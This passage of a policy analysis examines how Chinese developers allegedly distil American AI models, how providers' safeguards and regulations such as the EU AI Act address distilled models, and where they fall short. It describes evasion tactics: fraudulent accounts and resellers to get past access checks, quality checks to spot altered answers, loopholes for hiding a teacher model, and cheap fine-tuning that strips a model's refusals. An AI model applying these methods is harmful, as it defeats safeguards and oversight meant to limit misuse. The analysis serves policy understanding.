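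If the September advisory is right that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o, R1 far outperformed at least one of its teachers. In DeepSeek's own tests, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems and R1 scored 79.8%. OpenAI's o1, which the advisory doesn't list, scored about the same as R1, so DeepSeek could also have distilled a stronger model than GPT-4o.

Small developers have more trouble improving their models without a stronger teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0%, far below the 72.6% the same base model scored when trained on R1's answers.

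Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works better still. In *DeepScaleR*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to raise the AIME score of R1's smallest official student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 28.8% to 43.1%. The student was still far behind R1. A start-up like C therefore probably needs a strong teacher more than a company the size of Alibaba does, but that teacher can be an existing open-weight model.

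### Theory: refusals over many generations

A chain can also lose a model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Two theoretical papers from a group of Chinese physicists predict when this happens. The group compared its formulas with published data on how single models refuse requests, but did not test its predictions about chains on a real one.

In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) let R be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and S the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. In their theory, logit(R) + logit(S) = K, where logit(u) = ln[u/(1 − u)] and K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. They estimated K at 3.47 for one real model. With that value, a model could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones, but if its developer raised R to 95%, S would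 fall to 63%.

Each student in a chain is smaller than its teacher, so it starts with a fraction a less K, then recovers some through training, where γ is the strength of the teacher's influence. In the simplest case, where models have no overall leaning towards answering or refusing, K changes by about −aK + 4γ tanh(K/4) per generation. If γ is larger than a, K settles at a stable level above zero. If γ is smaller, K shrinks towards zero, and the last models refuse harmless requests as often as hazardous ones. With a strong initial leaning, the outcome can also depend on whether the original teacher's K was above a threshold.

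Du and colleagues derived this for weak teacher influence. *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to teacher influence of any strength and again predicted a critical transition between losing K and passing it on stably. The theory doesn't cover skill at maths or coding, so on this theory a long chain of ever smaller students could remain useful while losing its judgement about danger.

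### How much distillation has contributed so far

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers depend heavily on access to the strongest models. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these developers' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement". They add that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says more mildly that the developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted.

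The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the scale varied enormously between companies. In February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later published much larger counts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
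| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | September 2026 |

Uren gives the June figure. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figure for Alibaba, and Constantin (2026) gives the Moonshot figure in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the rows would count some exchanges twice. All the counts come from Anthropic, which supports chip export controls and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for them.

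In February, MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, so volume alone can't support a claim that distillation is the core of both companies' work. DeepSeek's official R1 students trained on about 4.3 billion tokens. To match that amount, MiniMax's exchanges would need to average about 330 tokens, the length of a short answer, while DeepSeek's would need to average almost 29,000.

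The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to tell how much a company gained. Even a small number can matter, since s1.1-32B made large gains from 1,000 of R1's answers. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Such requests might be more useful per exchange than ordinary questions.

Benchmarks do not answer this question either. SCSP, an American think tank, wants stronger protection against distillation, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) concedes that test scores cannot separate Chinese firms' own progress from gains due to distillation. In its chart of Epoch AI's index, which covers more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025.

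This timing does not fit well with distillation as the main cause. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", after most of the gap had closed, and the gap then widened while the campaigns were under way. Earlier undetected distillation could explain part of the narrowing, and American companies' rapid progress could explain the widening. The latest scores in SCSP's report are 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of five points.

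MiniMax's response to a new model is better evidence that new access matters. When Anthropic released the model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The company evidently thought the newest model's answers were worth having. Nathan Lambert, who warns in Interconnects against a panic over distillation, also thinks that stopping developers from jailbreaking APIs is important for keeping the American lead. He describes the extra reasoning data they seek as very useful for training.

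### Cutting off access

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so distillers there rely on grey-market resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

Developers can make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It also looks for coordinated accounts, since a request that looks innocent alone looks less innocent when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose usage looks more like a company's than a person's. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that all common distillation techniques have benign uses, so these checks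 will also flag some honest customers.

A distiller can avoid standing out at any one company by spreading its requests across several. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This sharing is useful even if no company can identify the whole campaign from its own records.

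Companies can also make their answers to suspected distillers less useful for training, and the agencies advise doing this through subtle changes. They also report that distillers run quality checks to detect such changes. Small changes may do little harm to the student model, while large ones are easier to detect and do more harm to any honest customer who receives them by mistake.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives early evidence that the company's latest safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低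 99%* ("Anthropic introduces new safeguards, cutting data stolen in distillation attacks by up to 99%"), the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its false-positive rate (honest use wrongly flagged) below 0.1%.

Even a 99% cut can leave many exchanges. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and 1% of that is about 30,000, which would match DeepSeek's February total in five days. The remaining exchanges might contain answers but little reasoning, so they would probably be less useful for training. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers moved to channels it does not recognise.

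Reports since then confirm that distillation continues. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), published on 17 November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and recruitment notices. It found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. But papers and patents often describe work from months earlier, so they can't show whether October's safeguards failed.

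### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Nine days later, Reuters reported that the safeguards were slowing two of the companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, according to the Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin, another person told Reuters that such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

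Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes. A block by OpenAI and Anthropic therefore sets Moonshot back only by the gap between their models and the best ones it can still query. If Google's model is a month behind Anthropic's on the skills Moonshot wants, even a perfect block at Anthropic would delay Moonshot by only about a month. A longer delay would require every company near the frontier to protect its models about equally well.

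The same reports also describe delays caused by a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule restricts Chinese companies' practice of renting American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later") explains that anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

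It is easy to credit the safeguards with delays that come from the chip rule. The sources' claims separate as follows:

| Reported or expected delay | Role of blocked access | Role of the chip rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.5 missed its November target | Part of the cause, according to one source | Probably small, as it took effect late in the month |
| GLM-5.5 may slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | Not given as the cause | Possible cause |
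| Moonshot's work has slowed | The cause, by an unstated amount | Not given as the cause |
| Moonshot's major releases may come 12 months or more apart, instead of six | Not given as the cause | The cause, if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |

The most dramatic figure, a doubling of the time between Moonshot's releases, is therefore a conditional forecast about chips and does not measure how much Moonshot depends on distillation. The evidence about distillation is thinner, consisting of anonymous accounts from people who gave no number of weeks and might find American safeguards a convenient explanation for a late product. Still, Z.ai and Moonshot would have had little reason to slow down if distillation had contributed nothing.

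Each of the two restrictions also makes the other harder to work around, so their combined effect could be larger than the sum of their separate effects. A developer without a strong teacher can do more of its own reinforcement learning, but that takes a great deal of computing. A developer short of chips can save computing by distilling from a strong teacher. The chip rule by itself may also push companies to distill more, since it makes a good teacher's answers more valuable.

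Companies differ in how exposed they are. Moonshot rents its training capacity abroad, has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. The Business Times reports that on 23 November the company also released GLM-5.4, which extends an older 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. If so, Z.ai's own engineering has already replaced some of what it lost.

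### Whether cutting access teaches rivals to innovate

Kevin Xu, of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, thinks this kind of adaptation is a reason to leave the access open. He argues, as Lambert reports in Interconnects, that Chinese companies will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead if they rely on distillation to stay near the frontier. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term advantage but might make the Chinese companies more competitive in the long run. Lambert compares this to the dispute over restricting advanced semiconductor technology.

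Xu's argument holds only if distillation displaces original research. It probably does in part, because a manager who can get an inexpensive improvement through distillation has less reason to fund uncertain research. But the two can also support each other. DeepScaleR went further with reinforcement learning because it started from a distilled model, and DeepSeek published influential methods while, according to the agencies, it was distilling American models. A company that loses access may put more effort into research and still get less out of it, since its experiments start from a weaker model.

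The length of the short-term advantage matters too. Suppose a block adds five months to a rival's lag in its first year, about the figure in the table above for a rival whose time horizon doubles every six months. If the rival then learns to progress as fast as the leaders, it stays five months further behind than before, and it can catch up only by progressing faster than they do. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rival's would have to double every three months for 25 months to recover those five months. Xu could still be right, but independence from American models wouldn't be enough. The block would also have to make Chinese developers progress faster than their American competitors.

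## What can rules achieve when a distilled model is released?

Limits on access stop mattering once a distiller has the answers it wants. But a student model affects few people until its developer publishes the weights or opens an API, and a government can set conditions on release for every model, distilled or not. Because whoever releases the model must meet those conditions, investigators don't need to prove a chain of distillation.

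### Two kinds of rule

A rule based on ancestry applies to a model because of how its developer made it. H.R. 8283, the House bill on model extraction, is mainly of this kind. A rule based on the model itself applies because of what the model can do, and asks whether it is safe to release. The two cover different models:

| | Distilled without permission | Built independently or with permission |
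| --- | --- | --- |
| Could help with a serious cyberattack | Both rules apply | Only the model-based rule applies |
| Not dangerous | Only the ancestry rule applies | Neither rule applies |

A model-based rule doesn't help a company whose complaint is commercial. If company B's copy of company A's model is harmless, B may publish it and undersell A. The rule suits a government that worries about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a model is just as dangerous whether or not its developer copied anyone. Du and colleagues derived in theory the possibility that a long chain of student models loses the ability to tell hazardous requests from harmless ones. The rule can account for this because a regulator can test each generation as it comes out.

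### Who is responsible for a model in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the most developed set of model-based rules. It puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, defined as whoever develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere in the world, and giving the model away counts as placing it on the market if done as part of a commercial activity.

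The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these terms. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer who uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU has placed it on the market. The developer, rather than the company that runs the repository, is the provider.

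The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

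If B trained its student on top of its own base model, B is the provider, even though A's model was the teacher. But the rules are much weaker for models that started from another developer's weights, as R1's official students and s1.1-32B did. A developer who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

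Distillation almost never takes that much compute. Compute for a given model grows with the number of training tokens, so a developer who fine-tunes a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as R1's was, would have to train on about 4.9 trillion more to cross the threshold. The samples DeepSeek used for R1's students total about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for an ordinary model drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a student with 32 billion parameters would still need about 170 billion tokens to reach this lower threshold, or 40 times what DeepSeek's samples contain.

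Compute is a reasonable guide to how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a model, but a poor one for distillation, since s1.1-32B gained a great deal from a thousand answers. The one-third test is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that a distilled student differs significantly from its base model. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so few developers will expect that decision.

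### Which computing counts

Distillation also complicates the 10²⁵ line, because a student gets cheaply what the teacher's developer paid for in compute. The guidelines count the compute for making the data but not for making the teacher:

| Computing used for | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
| --- | --- |
| Training the student | Yes |
| Training the base model whose weights the student started from | Yes |
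| Generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer threw away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher | No |

Generating the data can take more computing than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. If the teacher and student are the same size and the developer keeps one answer in ten, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate, more than three times the six needed to train on it. A distiller who bought the answers through an API would have to guess the teacher's size, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. Under the guidelines, the provider should give an estimate that is within 30% in its best judgement.

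Because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, a student could nearly match the capabilities of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay below the threshold. The Commission could designate the student anyway, but officials would first have to notice how capable it was. On a literal reading of the rules, a company could also lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it had generated.

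The Act also defines a high-impact model relative to the frontier, as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore argue that it has fallen too far behind the frontier to qualify. If officials accept that argument, a student model could escape the extra duties while being as dangerous as the models that had them a year earlier.

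### Must a provider name the teacher?

The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider that made or commissioned synthetic data must name every general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's summary where one exists. The form expressly mentions distillation and also covers feedback from AI graders.

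A company that distils a model directly must therefore name it. If everyone complied, company C would name B's model, B would name A's, and anyone could follow the links back without testing a single model. But a developer can get the same text in other ways, and for these the form asks for less:

| How the developer used the teacher | What the summary must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Queried it, or had someone else do so | The teacher's name |
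| Downloaded a public dataset of its answers | The dataset's name if it is large, otherwise a general description |
| Bought existing private logs from a reseller | Usually a general description of the data |
| Had it clean or label other data | No entry as synthetic data |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the provider used. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which is 0.05% of 10 trillion tokens of public text. So a distiller could train on a well-known collection of Claude's answers without naming the collection or Claude. A distiller that bought logs from a Chinese transfer station usually wouldn't have to name them either, unless it had commissioned them.

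Naming a teacher does not break any EU rule, but it could give the teacher's owner evidence of a breach of contract. Distillers who broke the terms therefore have a reason to lie. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, and the Commission can fine a provider that did not. The Commission would need to prove only one link, between the provider and the teacher it left out.

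### Open-source exemptions and the Commission's powers

Providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk or to models whose licences restrict use too much. A licence that charges companies above a certain scale is too restrictive, even if everyone else can use the model for free.

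Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up could be fined up to that amount even if it earns almost nothing.

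Providers don't need approval before a release, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. They can learn this before training ends. If a provider complies, officials have some time to ask questions while the weights are still private.

### The Senate draft

American negotiators have discussed going further. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that a Senate draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of those risks.

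The draft would apply to the most advanced models, whether or not they were distilled from other models. Three days later, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. It is therefore unclear whether the draft would cover foreign developers, or a student model some months behind the most advanced ones.

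By the end of September, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three other serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. MONITOR would also require approval before each release of an advanced model.

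A government's power to block releases works best against companies in its jurisdiction. If OpenAI published a model despite an order not to, American courts could punish it. To enforce an order against a company in Beijing, the United States would have to act through the American companies that host or sell the model.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot tested this limit in mid-July 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3, which the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes as its most capable model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 21 July, as Fedasiuk recounts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson,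 2026) reported that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew.

The weights were still private at that point. The model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), showed a countdown to 27 July, and with seven hours left, 1,821 people were waiting for the release. Moonshot published the weights that day (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

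American officials therefore had five days between naming Moonshot and the release, which went ahead on schedule. Even if H.R. 8283 had been law, it would not have let them stop the release, because the bill only penalises companies afterwards. In Europe, the Commission's new powers began six days after Moonshot published the weights.

The accusation also did not stop Microsoft, Amazon and Google from considering K3. A month later they were in early talks with Moonshot about hosting the model for a share of the revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). In early November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, also on Hugging Face.

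K3 probably falls into the AI Act's strictest class. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3's successor has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, training a model of that size passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1's base model. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to the total.

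K3's licence would probably rule out the open-source exemptions anyway. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), allows anyone to use K3 for internal research or build it into products, and refers other users to the licence. Large-scale commercial users need a paid licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

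So if Moonshot supplies K3 in the EU, it owes the Commission documentation, a representative, a training summary and a risk assessment. These duties apply whether or not Kratsios was right. If he was, and Moonshot queried Fable directly or had someone else do it, the summary must name Fable. K3.1 Pro's release three months after the Commission's powers took effect doesn't by itself show that the Act failed, because a provider that meets its duties may publish a model distilled from someone else's.

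### What hosting platforms can remove

Hugging Face, an American company, is the main public host for open weights. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mostly holds code and blocks ordinary files above 100 megabytes. Both can remove anything that breaks their own rules without a court order. Forcing them to remove a distilled model is harder, and some of the possible legal grounds are much stronger than others.

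Copyright is the usual basis for asking a host to remove material. American law protects a host from liability for its users' infringement if the host promptly removes material after a complaint from the copyright owner. After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, GitHub took down a tool for downloading them because Meta complained. Meta was complaining about its own weights, though, whereas A would be complaining about weights that B made, in which A probably has no copyright.

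Trade secret law gives A even less leverage over a host. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post, makes an exception for intellectual property claims. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act states that it is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal laws.

Sanctions would be stronger. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, Hugging Face could probably no longer provide the company with an account. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would have to remove a copy uploaded by an American with no connection to Moonshot. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, and GitHub removed its code. The following month the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. Sanctions law also exempts much of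 the trade in informational materials, but whether model weights qualify is unsettled.

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to recall a model falls on its provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can be liable if it knows it is storing illegal content and doesn't act quickly. That law defines illegal content broadly enough that it might include model weights put on the market in breach of the AI Act.

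China has its own hosts, including Alibaba's ModelScope for models and Gitee for code. China's Civil Code requires hosts to act on notices from rights holders, and Chinese regulators can order removals, but an American sanction or a Commission decision has no direct force there. Alibaba would probably not remove models voluntarily either, since the American agencies accuse it of distillation too.

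None of these measures can reach copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it almost at once because the team had skipped a required safety test. Other users had already saved the weights and uploaded them again. K3 is far bigger, at 1.56 terabytes according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) ("Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 model weights; high cost-effectiveness hits the US closed-source camp"). Even so, it takes only about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so a removal order that arrived the next morning would be too late.

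Removing a model this large still has some effect. Just holding K3's weights in memory takes about 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, so most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them. Users also lose an easy source of updates and corrections when the official page disappears.

### Ways round the rules

A developer can avoid the EU's duties by excluding Europe, as Tencent does in the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. It would then need documentation that the original developer may be the only one to have, which is a good reason to choose another model. The rule doesn't cover a European who downloads the weights for private use.

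Anonymous uploads are a harder problem, because the Commission would have nobody to question or fine. A model like K3 is unlikely to be first released this way, because it takes a large company to train. Moonshot also wants paying customers and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a lot to lose from a recall or a fine. Someone who reposts a model or fine-tunes a small one can more easily stay anonymous, and then only the host can do much about it.

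False statements about training data undermine disclosure rules more than safety rules. One false summary is enough to make the original teacher untraceable through disclosures. But the Commission can evaluate a model's abilities regardless of what its provider wrote about the teacher, and it can also demand training records.

The Act's requirements are fairly light for small developers. Most of them stay below 10²³ FLOP or the one-third threshold, and small companies have to give fewer details in the training summary about the websites they scraped. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has published a completed form for its Apertus model, so public research groups can manage the paperwork.

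This leniency creates the gap for distilled students. The Commission could close it by setting a lower compute threshold for distillation than for other fine-tuning, but officials would then have to establish which developers had distilled, and so would again face the difficulty of proving ancestry. A large jump in test scores would be a better trigger, because officials could tell that a student differs from its base model without having to establish why. The guidelines already allow for using benchmarks in future, though for a different purpose, which is deciding which models count as general-purpose.

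### Which releases the EU's rules reach

| Release | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- |
| A large developer, in any country, offers its own model in the EU | The developer |
| A developer excludes the EU, but another company puts the model in a product there | The company selling the product |
| A developer fine-tunes someone else's model on a teacher's answers and publishes the student | Usually nobody, for the changes |
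| Someone uploads a model anonymously | Nobody, though a host may remove it |
| Someone keeps a copy after a recall | Nobody, unless they supply it to others |

The rules are therefore strongest for large new models, which few companies can make, and weakest for small student models, which are usually less dangerous. The worrying exception is a modified version of a large model. A developer could fine-tune K3 to stop refusing hazardous requests, using far less than a third of the original compute, and publish the result without becoming its provider. Moonshot would remain responsible for the version of K3 it released but could not recall the modified copy.

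## What can rules achieve when a distilled model is sold or used?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. A company that serves a model of that size to many customers needs a data centre or a cloud contract, a way to take payments and, usually, corporate buyers. Governments can regulate all of these even after the weights have spread too widely to be recalled. The rules can name a model or its developer, so governments don't have to prove which teacher model it was distilled from. Their effect depends on how much of the model's use passes through companies that a government can regulate, and on how many of the models derived from it the rules cover.

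### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 needs its 1.56 terabytes of weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, which makes a free program for running language models, the easiest way to run K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Lambda, an American cloud company, runs it on 16 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64, which would cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, according to 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* ("My boss asked me to deploy the free K3, so I first worked out the machine-room bill we 'couldn't afford'", 2026).

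Renting the chips is cheaper. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, at its spot rate, a discount price for capacity that the provider can take back. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens through its API, so $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens. If we ignore the API's charges for input, renting saves money only for a customer who generates more than about 1,200 tokens a second around the clock. Most customers will therefore buy from a host, and a law that binds hosts would reach them. Thousands of companies could afford $560,000 a year if they had a strong reason to run K3 themselves, but even they would probably rent the chips from a provider.

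Many of the hosts are within reach of American law. According to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* ("Moonshot says Kimi K3 is a model 'everyone can use', but the cheapest ticket is 2 million"), Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were among the companies that supported K3 on the day of its release. Nebius is Dutch and the other four are American. Huawei's Ascend chips also supported K3 that day, so Chinese hosts have an alternative to Nvidia.

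### Models that need no host

Small models escape all of this because their users can run them without a cloud contract or paying anyone. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up about 7 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Most people who installed "DeepSeek" at home in 2025 were running one of the six smaller models officially distilled from R1, as ifanr (2026) points out in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* ("The biggest benefit of Kimi K3's release isn't that you can download it"). Moonshot released no such small versions with K3. Holding the full model would take at least 25 of Apple's 2024 Mac minis with maximum memory, and they would run it very slowly.

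Other developers could still make small versions of K3 by training student models on its answers. A thousand of R1's answers were enough to train s1.1-32B. A rule on hosts would probably never reach a similar student of K3, but that student would be much less capable than K3 at most things.

Mid-sized models are more worrying for security. Z.ai has a 750-billion-parameter model that would take up about 375 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. A criminal could rent such a server from a careless or foreign host, so rules on deployment mainly constrain people who want to stay in legitimate business. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China reported that safeguards on Z.ai's newest open-weight model could be weakened very cheaply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese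 AI, House Says* (2026), the report found that the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3 and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) also cites public accounts of break-ins at several South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### How much use passes through large hosts?

Nobody has published a reliable figure. The two numbers that come up most often in this debate measure something else.

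Bot Mutiny cites the House report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading repository of open models. The repository is evidently Hugging Face, which counts a download of a tiny model the same as a download of K3. A company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers, while a student's test script might download the same files every night. The figure shows that developers are very interested in Chinese models, but not who uses them most or whose computers they run on.

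The other, larger number is Fedasiuk's claim that Chinese open models account for the majority of global AI workloads. The claim links to an article on OpenTools, a site about AI tools, and the article's URL mentions a 60% market share. This is too little evidence for a claim about the whole world. If the 60% came from a marketplace where developers pick among many models, it would leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly.

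Company records give a better idea, but only for a few companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny reports that a service provider owns the servers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include either one.

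Most use of the largest open models probably passes through commercial hosts because the hardware is expensive, while much use of small models probably does not. Models of a given ability will also become easier to run without a commercial host, since they tend to need less hardware every year.

### Export controls and financial sanctions

Supplying a company on the Entity List with any item covered by American export rules requires a licence, which officials refuse by default for most AI companies on the list. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a Washington think tank that wants distillers listed, points out that these items include some that are crucial for developing and running AI.

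However, the list does not restrict what Americans can get from a listed company. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Americans can still download its models. In September 2026, NIST identified one of them as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The listing may have slowed Z.ai by making chips harder to get, but it hasn't kept Z.ai's models out of American products.

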